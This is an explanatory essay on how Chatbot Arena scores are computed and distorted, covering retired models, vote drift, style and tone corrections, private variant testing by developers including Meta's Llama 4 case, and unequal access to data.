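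LMArena doesn't explain in its introduction to Arena-Rank how the package codes "both are bad" votes. Counting such a vote as half a win for each model is questionable, because failing the same hard prompt doesn't show that two models are equally good.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a dataset of Arena votes, codes "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss. This preserves the fact that voters disliked both answers, but it doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, in which one model's loss is always the other's win. It would also lower a model's average as voters' standards rise. In the example above, the stronger model's average result would fall from 0.53 to 0.48, even though neither model had changed.

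Among current models, the narrowing of score gaps may be fairly constant, since the site-wide share of "both are bad" votes barely changed between 2023 and 2024. The effect is larger for old models that stay in battles. Two of them can appear to converge as voters become less satisfied with both, while a pair that left the site early keeps the wide gap it had when voters were easier to please. Votes from converted chats tend to widen gaps because they include no ties or rejections.

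### What happens when Arena retires a model

A retired model no longer appears in battles, so its score is based on old votes. Arena's current policy gives three example reasons for retiring a model: the public can no longer use it, its developer has a newer one in the same series, or several companies offer models that are cheaper and strictly better. Retirement was already common by spring 2025. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, 205 of 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. That share was 80% for proprietary models and nearly 90% for open ones.

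Old votes become a problem if visitors' requests change afterward. A simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* tests this with four models and two kinds of task. The percentages below give the first model's results, with ties as half a win:

| Pair | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 60% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% |
| B against C | 70% | 60% |
| B against D | 90% | 20% |
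| C against D | 70% | 10% |

The simulation runs 1,000 battles mostly on Task 1, then another 1,000 that shift toward Task 2. In one version, all four models (A, B, C and D) take part throughout. In the other, D leaves after the first 1,000 battles. When D leaves, B and C rank higher than they do when it stays, and A and D rank lower.

We can see why by fitting the win rates directly. To keep the calculation simple, let each phase contain only one task and divide its battles evenly among the available pairs. The scores below are relative to the average of the four models:

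| Model | D stays | D leaves | D leaves, equal weight for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | +53 | +35 |
| B | +31 | +74 | +91 |
| C | −44 | +6 | +7 |
| D | −26 | −133 | −133 |

D is poor at Task 1 and much better at Task 2, but it leaves after the first phase. B and C benefit because they keep their easy wins over D from that phase and never face it in the second, when it would have been stronger. B overtakes A even though both models stayed throughout, so one model's departure can change the order of the others.

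The last column is a test of Arena's claim that reweighting keeps scores unbiased. Arena said it introduced its present weights in July 2025 partly because retired models receive too few new votes. Weighting corrects for how often a pair meets, but here it increases B's lead over A, and it can't replace the Task 2 votes that D never received.

A new model can gain or lose by the same mechanism. Suppose E, an exact copy of D, enters just as D leaves. D has only Task 1 votes and E has only Task 2 votes. The same kind of fit puts E about 270 points above D and predicts that E would win 83% of battles between them. The true figure is 50%, because they are the same model. These scores fail the fairness test that a score shouldn't depend on when a model enters.

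The simulation shows that the error is possible, but real errors are probably much smaller. B's simulated lead over D changes by 622 points between the two tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Grok 4.1 changed by 110 points between general and Expert prompts. Chen and colleagues' steady results for 2024 are also reassuring, though an average over thousands of pairs can hide pairs that moved in opposite directions.

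In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark retired ones. It disputed several of the paper's other claims but didn't address the retirement simulation. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the public list of retired models dates from 15 June 2025. The list helps readers identify scores based on old votes but doesn't correct those scores.

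### Why new and retired models need a link

A battle requires two working models, so a new model can never meet one that has already retired. The fit has to work out the gap between them through a third model that has faced both:

new − retired = (new − link) + (link − retired)

If one model links an older model to a newer one through 1,000 decisive battles against each, the estimated gap between their scores has a margin of error of about ±30 points. With twenty such links, the margin falls to ±7. This random error is manageable if Arena keeps enough models in battles long enough to face both generations.

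Errors caused by drift are harder to remove. Comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 one may depend on a chain of comparisons across several generations. If each of four links has an independent standard error of 5 points, the total standard error is 10 points. But if rising standards or changing prompts shift every link by 5 points in the same direction, those shifts add up to an error of 20 points, and more votes won't reduce it.

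*The Leaderboard Illusion* also tests the effect of poor connections between models by simulating 2,000 battles among seven models with known strengths. When every model could meet every other, the fitted scores put them in the correct order. When each model met only some of the others, the order of the bottom four was wrong. Some of that error may be chance, since two neighbours among those four were only 50 points apart. If no chain of battles linked two groups of models, the votes would contain no information about the gap between the groups.

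### Would a score that changes over time help?

Chess and Go players improve and decline, so statisticians have developed ratings that follow a player's whole career. Whole-History Rating, which Rémi Coulom published in 2008, gives each player a separate strength at each date. It assumes that changes in strength follow a bell curve:

s(t₂) − s(t₁) has mean 0 and variance w² × (t₂ − t₁)

The constant w determines how quickly strength can change. If the variance grows by 100 square points a month, a typical change is 10 points after one month and 35 after a year. The method finds the strength histories that best balance this assumption against all the game results.

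TrueSkill Through Time, introduced in 2007, applies a similar idea to TrueSkill. It carries information forward from earlier games and backward from later ones, repeating until the estimates settle. Both methods can therefore revise old ratings, unlike Elo or Glicko. For example, if you beat an unknown player in January and that player turns out by June to be a champion, your January rating rises.

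That backward revision is useful for AI models too, but Arena's Bradley–Terry fit already provides it by using all the votes together. The assumption that strength changes over time is less suitable, because a frozen model doesn't improve with play. The method could wrongly attribute changes in the voters or prompts to the model. It would also make old scores look more uncertain than they should. With the variance above, a retired model's margin would grow from ±5 points to about ±96 in two years, even though its weights hadn't changed.

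Modeling strength as changing over time makes more sense for a product name whose underlying model changes without notice. But even then, developers usually replace the model in one step instead of altering it a little every day. When Arena knows the date of a change, it is simpler and more accurate to treat each version as a separate competitor.

For frozen models, these methods should let the voting conditions vary by date, not the models' strengths. A bonus shared by every model in a given month would cancel out of every battle. A monthly multiplier on the gaps between scores would not cancel out, so it could correct for changes in how often people vote "both are bad". Estimating separate strengths for coding, writing and other tasks could correct for changes in the prompts.

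Langholf's simpler suggestion for long-running competitions is to give old results less weight. If each month's weight is 90% of the next month's, a year-old vote counts for 28% of a new one and a two-year-old vote for 8%. This keeps a ranking close to current conditions but discards much of the evidence needed to compare this year's models with last year's.

Fading weights also cause a problem for retired models in Langholf's system. Its formula pulls every rating toward the average, and this pull becomes relatively stronger as a player's results lose weight. A weak retired model would therefore slowly climb the leaderboard without receiving any new votes.

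### Fixed reference models and dated votes

Chen and colleagues used frozen models to remove most of the drift from absolute judgements. They took 18 frozen models that each had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in the share of "both are bad" votes on pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted this change from the model's own results. Before the correction, the share rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. Afterward, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, though three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall.

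Arena could apply the same idea to its scores by keeping a set of frozen models in battles permanently. This year's new models would then meet some of the same opponents as last year's, and a change in the score gaps between the frozen models would show that voters or prompts had changed. Detecting a 10-point change in one such gap takes about 9,300 decisive battles in each period. The two periods together would take four to five days of Arena's entire traffic at its August 2024 level.

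The reference models would have to be replaced gradually, because battles between a 2023 model and a current leader are usually too lopsided to be informative. Each new reference model should overlap with the old ones for several months. Open-weight models are sensible choices because their developers can't withdraw them. The drawback is that visitors would see more weak answers, whereas Arena's retirement policy favours newer and better models.

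Published weights don't guarantee identical answers either, because the host can change the system prompt or the limit on answer length. Chen and colleagues checked 40 frozen models, and only eight had a stable average answer length. Llama 3 70B's answers grew 5.9% longer each month. Arena would therefore have to keep the whole setup constant, including the weights. It already lists some image models separately when different hosts run them.

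Chen and colleagues could do their study because LMSYS had released the time of every vote. If Arena released dates for its current votes, outsiders could check a comparison between two models using only the months in which both were active. For models that never overlapped, Arena could publish the estimated gap with its own margin of error and show which models link them.

An even stricter reference would be a set of saved prompts and answers. If a panel judged the same pairs of answers every year, neither the prompts nor the models could explain a change in the votes. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking people which answer is better and, separately, whether each answer is acceptable. They recommend publishing both the raw and the corrected measures, because a higher standard may reflect a real change in what people need from AI.

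## How much of a new model's score comes from style?

A frozen model's style, including the length of its answers and how much formatting it uses, stays the same for as long as it is on an arena. A new model's style may be very different from its rivals', and voters respond to style as well as content. On Scale AI's arena, an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other one, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If the rest were ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the votes that picked a winner, which corresponds to a lead of 210 points.

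Better models may also write more, so these figures don't prove that voters like length. LMSYS had to separate quality from length in August 2024, when users wondered why GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the scores.

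### How the correction works

Like Arena's correction for bias in converted chats, style control adds terms to the Bradley–Terry regression. For a battle between models A and B, there are four:

log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + γ₁Z_length + γ₂Z_lists + γ₃Z_headers + γ₄Z_bold

The strengths, s, are in natural-logarithm units. Each Z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, either length in tokens or the number of lists, headers or bold passages. Each γ is that feature's effect on votes and doesn't count towards the ranking.

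Every Z starts as a difference divided by a sum:

(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33). LMSYS then puts the four features on a common scale so that readers can compare their coefficients. The usual method is to divide each feature by its standard deviation.

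LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting only and with length only:

| Feature | All four | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Multiplying by 173.7 converts these coefficients to Arena points. With all four features in the regression, one standard deviation of extra length is worth 43 points, compared with 5 for lists, 4 for headers and 3 for bold text. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when length is left out of the regression, probably because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

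Suppose that the invented new model Elm beats Oak in 60% of their battles, which is a 70-point lead. The next table uses LMSYS's coefficients, with invented averages for the two models' answers and invented standard deviations of 0.25 for length and 0.5 for the other features:

| Feature | Elm | Oak | Difference divided by sum | Standard deviations | Elm's advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
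| Length in tokens | 900 | 500 | 0.29 | 1.14 | 49 |
| Lists | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Headers | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Bold passages | 10 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 |

Style accounts for about 60 of the 70 points. After the correction, Elm leads Oak by only 10 points, so it should win about 51% of their battles if both models write in the same style. (A real fit uses the differences in each battle, not the averages.)

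The regression estimates style effects mostly from variation between battles of the same two models. If Elm always wrote exactly 1.8 times as much as Oak, their battles couldn't show whether Elm won because of its length or its content. But if the ratio varies, the regression can detect whether Elm wins more often when it writes much more than Oak.

### Which models moved in 2024

Grok-2 mini moved furthest of the twenty models in LMSYS's overall comparison, falling from 6th place to 18th. The version compared was dated 13 August 2024 and was only weeks old at the time. GPT-4o mini, in a version dated 18 July, fell from 6th to 11th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first.

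On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, while GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

Length has by far the largest coefficient, but it wasn't the main factor for every model. Correcting only for length moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while correcting only for formatting moved it to 8th. Its plain formatting seems to have lost it more votes than its short answers did. Grok-2 mini fell to 15th with either correction alone.

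### What Arena corrects now

LMSYS presented style control as an additional view of the leaderboard, and Arena later made it the default. The switch probably came before July 2025, because Arena has logged every change of method in its changelog since then and this one isn't listed.

Some leaderboards have no style correction. Arena's dataset of past leaderboards, released in April 2026, has versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but only one version for web development and for each of the image and video leaderboards. Voters on those boards judge a working website, a picture or a clip, so counts of headers and bold text would mean little. Visual polish could still win votes there, much as formatting does in text, and the scores include any advantage it brings.

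The text leaderboard shows scores corrected for style by default, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 1,527 points on 22 November already include the correction. The vision and document leaderboards presumably show corrected scores too, because Arena has announced an exception only for search.

On 6 August 2025, Arena opened the search leaderboard, which ranks models that look things up online. Twenty days later Arena returned it to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, explaining that style affects votes differently in search than in ordinary chat and that it wanted to study the difference first. As of late October 2026, the changelog records no reversal of this decision.

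*Search Arena* (2026) analysed about 12,000 votes on search models. The coefficient for length was 0.334, or 58 points per standard deviation, according to Paper Notes, a site that summarises research. For purely factual questions it was 0.156, or 27 points. The study also found that the number and type of citations influence votes. LMSYS's style correction covers four features but not citations, so a new search model that cites many pages would keep that advantage.

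The kind of source an answer cited also affected votes. LMArena, in its own account of the data, found that voters favoured answers citing technology sites, community platforms and social media, and were less likely to favour those citing Wikipedia.

### The top of the text board with and without correction

Arena still publishes uncorrected text scores, and style continues to affect the order of the leading models. The table compares Arena's uncorrected scores from late October 2026 with Arena's default scores from mid-November:

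| Model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,526 ±7 | 1,522 ±5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,516 ±7 | 1,507 ±6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,513 ±6 | 1,502 ±5 |
| Muse Wonder | 1,501 ±8 | 1,511 ±6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,491 ±4 | 1,504 ±4 |

The uncorrected table shows a clear improvement from Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 22 points higher with a margin of about ±7 on the difference. The corrected table shows no sign of improvement, as Fable 5.1 scores 2 points lower, well within the margin of error. The correction also moves Meta's Muse Wonder above Claude Opus 5.5.

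The tables are a few weeks apart, so new votes could explain some of the changes. They probably don't explain much of the change for Fable 5.1, whose corrected score has stayed within two points of its first published value. The most likely reason for its change is that Fable 5.1 writes longer or more heavily formatted answers than Fable 5, though neither table lists answer lengths.

### Tone, emoji and flattery

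A cheerful answer can have the same length and formatting as a dry one. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, therefore added emoji count and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each chatbot's side of the conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, equal to leads of 100 and 220 points. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Arena also found that very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, and suggests that this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the visitor wants to be insulted.

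These win rates reflect differences in model strength as well as tone, so the 100 points don't measure the effect of cheerfulness alone. The regression is a better guide because it accounts for strength. When Arena corrected for style, tone and emoji together, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell. Meta had customised that version to optimise for human preference, according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025).

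Arena reports that a positive tone still helped when it removed the formatting terms and kept only tone and emoji. This is an easier test to pass than one that includes the formatting terms, because if cheerful answers also tend to have more formatting, the estimated effect of tone will include some of the effect of formatting.

In 2025 LMArena planned to add this correction to every category. Arena's 2026 dataset distinguishes only between scores with and without style control, and the changelog doesn't mention tone or emoji. A new model may therefore still gain from cheerful responses.

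Liu (2026) analysed 140,000 Arena battles and found no clear effect from flattery. The p-value was 0.72, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large 72% of the time. Flattery may still have an effect, because a score that measures flattery poorly would give the same result. Length mattered most in this analysis too.

Liu also measured how well a regression predicts votes from style alone. Given one battle that the left-hand model won and one that it lost, the regression identified the win 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Style therefore helps predict which model wins, but leaves most of the outcome unexplained. Some of its predictive power may reflect quality, if better models write differently.

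The corrections from LMSYS, Scale AI and LMArena have no term for how confident an answer sounds. If voters prefer a firm wrong answer to a hesitant right one, that preference stays in the score unless it correlates with length, formatting or tone.

### Why the correction may not fit a new model

A new model's votes have almost no effect on the style correction applied to its score. Gemini 4 Neon's 5,555 votes in November were 0.06% of the votes on the text leaderboard, so style effects fitted to the whole record come almost entirely from other models' battles. Applying them to Neon assumes that voters respond to its style as they do to other models' styles.

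Suppose extra length helps Elm only half as much as it helped earlier models, perhaps because Elm pads its answers and voters notice. The correction still subtracts 49 points for length, although length added only about 25. Elm's corrected score is then about 25 points too low, and more votes for Elm would hardly change that. If length helps Elm more than it helped earlier models, the corrected score is too high.

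Voters' tastes may also have changed since many of the votes were cast. LMSYS found a small positive effect for lists in 2024, whereas Liu's later analysis found a slight negative effect for bullet points. The two regressions are not identical, so this is only weak evidence of a change. But if tastes have changed, adjusting for style could lower the score of a new model that uses many bullet points, even though bullet points no longer win votes.

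The correction can miss a new kind of style entirely, because any advantage that the regression's terms don't capture stays in the model's score. If a developer trained Elm to open every answer with a friendly remark, and this was worth 20 points, Elm would keep nearly all 20. Arena could add a term for friendly remarks, but only after someone had noticed the pattern and found a way to measure it.

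The hardest problem is that extra length can be useful content. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. A regression on ordinary votes can't fully separate the effect of length from that of quality, so it may subtract points for a useful explanation as if it were padding. The *Search Arena* coefficients are consistent with this concern, since extra length helped about half as much on factual questions, where there is less to explain.

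Scale AI's correction for loading time raises the same difficulty. Its voters tended to prefer the slower answer, and Scale AI suspects they associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer. But thinking models are generally slower, and Scale AI found the extra thinking helps on difficult prompts. Correcting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh and the ordinary version from second to fourth. If the extra thinking improved some of the answers, the correction removed part of that improvement's effect on the score along with the effect of waiting.

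### Should style count?

People who use a chatbot have to read its answers, so a clear layout is useful in itself, even to experts. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena where researchers ask questions about scientific literature and vote on the answers. The team examined 200 votes involving OpenAI's o3, a strong model on that arena, and identified clear structure as one of four strengths. Two others were fuller explanations of the cited papers and wider coverage, both of which usually take more words. Common faults of losing answers included missing detail and incoherent structure.

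On this view, an uncorrected score measures what people get when they use the model as released, while a score with points subtracted for length and headers describes a version of the model that nobody has used.

A model's formatting is often easy to change. Scale AI showed voters the raw output of o3 and o4-mini, which often lacked formatting, and both models ranked low. Correcting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. A developer could probably fix much of this with one line of instructions, so o3's uncorrected rank reflected a formatting setting more than its abilities. But when Scale AI also corrected for length and loading time, o3 fell back to ninth.

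Another argument for correction is that style can make an answer look more reliable than it is. The clearest evidence comes from citations. Zhao and colleagues compared their coefficients with those from *Search Arena*, whose voters came from the general public:

| Feature | *Search Arena* | *SciArena* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Citations that support the answer | +0.29 | +0.155 |
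| Citations that don't support the answer | +0.27 | −0.154 |

*Search Arena* found that its general voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, whereas the researchers voting on *SciArena* marked answers down for citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the text. The general voters seem to have treated a citation as a sign of quality without checking it, so a new model can easily gain votes by adding citations without improving its answers. Voters may treat headers and confident summaries the same way, but these findings cover only citations.

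*SciArena* also removes much of the style before anyone votes. It prompts every model to write plain text, then uses a second language model to make the format consistent. Length still affected votes, but its coefficient was 0.141, compared with about 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.33 on *Search Arena*. We can't attribute the whole difference to the plain format, because *SciArena* also has expert voters and a narrower range of questions. Showing some voters the answers with their original formatting would have isolated the effect of formatting, but *SciArena* didn't do this.

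A proper experiment would change the style of an answer and keep its content. A platform could take one answer from a new model, have a second model rewrite it with headers, lists and bold text but no new information, and show voters the two versions as a battle. If the rewrite really added and removed nothing, any preference must come from the style. Detecting an effect of 20 points with 80% probability would take about 2,400 decisive votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, but the tone study that followed in 2025 again relied on ordinary votes.

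Without such experiments, the size of the correction for any new model is a guess based on how voters treated other models. There is therefore a stronger case for publishing both scores than for publishing only one. The uncorrected score suits someone who will use the model with its default settings, and the corrected score suits a company that will impose its own length and format. When the two scores differ as much as they do for Fable 5.1, anyone who claims that the new version is better than the old one should say which score they are using.

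## Do developers gain by testing many versions and publishing the best?

A developer can test several private variants (unreleased versions of a model) on Arena to learn which style voters like, then release the winner. Testing several versions and publishing only the favorable results is called selective disclosure.

The version that scores best in such a test was probably lucky with its voters and prompts, but voters probably also really do like it better than the other versions. New votes gradually remove the advantage it got from luck, but not the advantage it has because voters prefer it.

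### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of Elm, whose true score is 1,470. After 1,000 decisive votes each, the standard error is 11 points, so one copy might score 1,458 and another 1,487. Each score is a fair estimate on its own, but if the developer publishes only the highest of the ten, that score will almost always be too high.

The average size of the error is:

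excess = c × standard error

Here c is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The table gives the excess in Arena points:

| Identical variants | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each | Chance that the winner's 95% interval is entirely too high |
|---|---|---|---|
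| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 22% |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 50% |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 72% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, and going from 10 to 27 adds only 5 points. But 22 points is a large difference near the top of the text leaderboard, where 19 points separated second place from tenth on 22 November.

The published margin of error gives no warning of this, because it doesn't allow for the developer's choice of the highest of 27 scores.

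Votes collected after release reduce the part of a model's score that is due to luck. If Arena adds 1,000 new votes to the 1,000 it collected privately, an excess of 22 points falls to 11 on average. After 9,000 new votes, it falls to about 2. Arena could also discard the private votes and restart the score at release. This would remove the excess immediately, but the new model's score would have a wide margin of error for longer.

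### When the variants really differ

Developers rarely test identical copies. Their variants may differ in training data, tone or length, so some really are more popular than others. Let S be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores and E the standard error of each measured score. The winner's average advantage over a typical variant then has two parts:

real gain = c × S² / √(S² + E²)

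luck = c × E² / √(S² + E²)

For ten variants with 1,000 votes each, this gives:

| Standard deviation of true scores | Real gain | Luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| 20 | 27 | 8 | 35 |

The more the variants differ, the less luck matters, because the top scorer is more likely to have won on merit.

Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points and the developer's ten variants are on average 30 points worse than a rival's only model. The developer's winner will enter the leaderboard about 5 points ahead of the rival, but will fall to about 3 points behind once fresh votes have removed the effect of luck. Even then, private testing will have given the developer a model 27 points better than its average variant, and further votes will not erase that gain.

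Those 27 points reflect how often the released model wins, so they aren't a measurement error. Whether they are unfair depends on what the score is for, since the rival might also have found a better variant if it had tested ten. If the variants differ mainly in style, the developer has found the style that voters like best, and its model may be no better at anything else.

### The Llama 4 episode

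The best-known case involves Llama 4, a family of models whose weights Meta published in early April 2025. Meta promoted one of them, Maverick, by citing an arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" in its launch statement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*. That score put the model in second place.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta had tested at least 27 private variants on the main arena during the previous month. The total was 43 including those on the separate arena for questions about images.

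The experimental version was not the model that people could download. According to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a copy of a news report from The Verge, researchers found that Meta's fine print described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality". On 8 April, in a statement reproduced by Willison, LMArena said that Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the arena and promised to tighten its rules.

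The downloadable Maverick entered in 32nd place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for months. LMArena scored only this version from then on.

The Decoder cautions that, despite the fall of 30 places, the gaps between many of these models were marginal. It also points out that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a low place on the arena didn't necessarily mean a poor model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* provides a more useful, independent measure, placing the model 15th of 101 at its release on an index that combines results from many tests. That put it in the top 15% of Epoch AI's list, while 32nd place was roughly the top 13% of the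 243 public models on the arena. The two lists contain different models, so the comparison is rough, but Epoch AI's placing fits the released version's arena rank much better than the experimental version's.

We can't tell how much Meta gained by choosing among its variants, because neither Meta nor LMArena has published the other variants' scores and the version that reached second place had also been tuned for voters. If all 27 variants had been identical and received 1,000 votes each, luck alone would have added about 22 points to the highest score. The more important problem was that Meta advertised one model with another model's score.

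Arena now requires a model listed before release to match the released version, which addresses that problem directly. The rule doesn't stop a developer from tuning a model for Arena's voters, as long as it releases the same model to everyone.

### The audit of private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month and examined private testing across the industry. It combined records of about two million battles with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers. Because the public records leave out private variants, the team also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, asking the hidden models in each one who had made them. Arena discards votes from such conversations, so the survey shouldn't have affected the rankings.

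"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon on the main arena, but none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Two of the Meta variants were identified from a single answer each, and the researchers couldn't assign another 14 models to any company. The survey ran just before the Llama 4 launch, when Meta was probably testing more than usual.

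The paper's lead authors work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has models on the leaderboard. They began investigating after one of those models, Aya Expanse, seemed to be getting too few battles. Another author works at the Allen Institute for AI, which also enters models. The paper discloses Cohere's involvement, and its statistical arguments don't depend on who makes them. But its choice of comparisons to emphasise deserves some caution, as does Arena's reply, since Arena was defending its own product.

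*The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena disagree about whether developers had equal access to testing. The paper argues that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants in parallel. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

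That comparison leaves out Meta and Google, which ran the most private tests in the survey. The Cohere models also include variants that the team submitted for its research, and the company had never used private testing before. In the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that its earlier policy hadn't made this clear, even if Arena never refused anyone.

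Private testing was common. By 27 April 2025, Arena had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with just over 400 evaluations of public ones.

### Two experiments with submitted variants

The team couldn't see the scores of other companies' variants, so they submitted their own. In March 2025, they entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that the copies were the same:

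| Pair | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Approximate margin on the gap | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1,069 | 1,052 | 17 | ±30 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya Vision 32B | 1,097 | 1,059 | 38 | ±34 | 9 |

Arena correctly objected that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores were not substantially different. A gap of 17 points is unremarkable for two scores with margins of about 21 points each. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that published only the higher score would still have gained about 8 points over the average of the two and moved past four other models by luck alone.

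The second pair better reflects what developers do in practice. Both versions of Aya Vision 32B were candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some internal tests. The gap between them is a little larger than its margin of error, so at least some of it is probably real. One pair can't establish how much variants usually differ, but it shows that a developer may find it hard to predict which of two good candidates voters will prefer.

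### Is the gain 11 points or 100?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also simulates the gain from testing up to 50 variants, but it reports the result inconsistently. It gives a gain in the best score of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected best score. The technical appendix supports the second figure.

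Arena objected that the size of the gain came from a spread in quality that the team had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this falls to zero as new votes arrive.

For identical variants, the paper and Arena nearly agree on the excess. The paper's formula approximates c as √(2 ln N), which is somewhat too high, and gives 17.7 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The exact value of c gives 14.3 points. If a quarter of the votes are ties, which narrows the margins, the excess is about 12 points, close to Arena's estimate.

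The larger numbers come from assuming that the variants differ. For 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the paper gives a gain of about 56 points. The exact calculation gives 47, of which 43 are real and 4 are luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls the whole gain bias and concludes that it never disappears, while Arena counts only the luck as bias and concludes that it disappears quickly. Arena considers the rest a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

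Arena is right that the 100-point figure is not evidence about its actual leaderboard, and that fresh votes remove the effect of luck. But its 11-point estimate leaves out most of a developer's potential gain. To measure the full gain, we would need the scores of real private variants, which Arena has.

### Unequal exposure

A private variant also brings its developer more battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* measured how often each model appeared and reported the highest daily share that any of a company's models reached:

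| Company | Highest share of a day's battles |
|---|---|
| Google | 34% |
| OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22% |
| Meta | 18% |
| Allen Institute for AI | 3% |
| Reka | 3% |

These figures exaggerate the typical difference for the same reason that the best of several scores is too high. Each is a company's maximum over many models and days, and each day's share comes from only 100 to 200 battles. Google had 25 models in the survey and Reka had one, so Google had more chances to record a high share. Still, chance can't explain OpenAI's 34%. GPT-4.5 appeared 34 times in 100 battles, where a 3% share would have produced about three appearances.

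Arena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Large companies often had several of these models. The explanation is plausible, but the Google model with the highest share was a private variant called "enigma", and visitors couldn't have known it was good.

Extra battles don't raise a model's expected score, but they do give the developer more data on what visitors ask.

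### Who receives the data

When a developer runs a model through its own API, it receives every prompt that Arena sends to the model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers doesn't see those prompts, but under the policy at the time, it could ask Arena for 20% of the data from its models' battles, including the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates each company's access to data from its share of all battles. By this estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with published weights together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%.

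Arena disputed an earlier version of the last figure, saying that open models made up 40.9% of battles once models such as Llama and Gemma were included. The paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is almost entirely about which models count as open. Neither total changes the finding that two companies received as much data as all the open models together. But two companies with many popular models would receive a large share even under equal sampling, so the shares alone don't prove favouritism.

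Testing more private variants can quickly increase a company's share of prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

This data is more useful because some prompts recur. The team examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025. In an average month, about 20% of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer with one month's prompts therefore already has some of the next month's, although Arena reduces the benefit by limiting votes from the most common prompts.

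### Does training on Arena data help?

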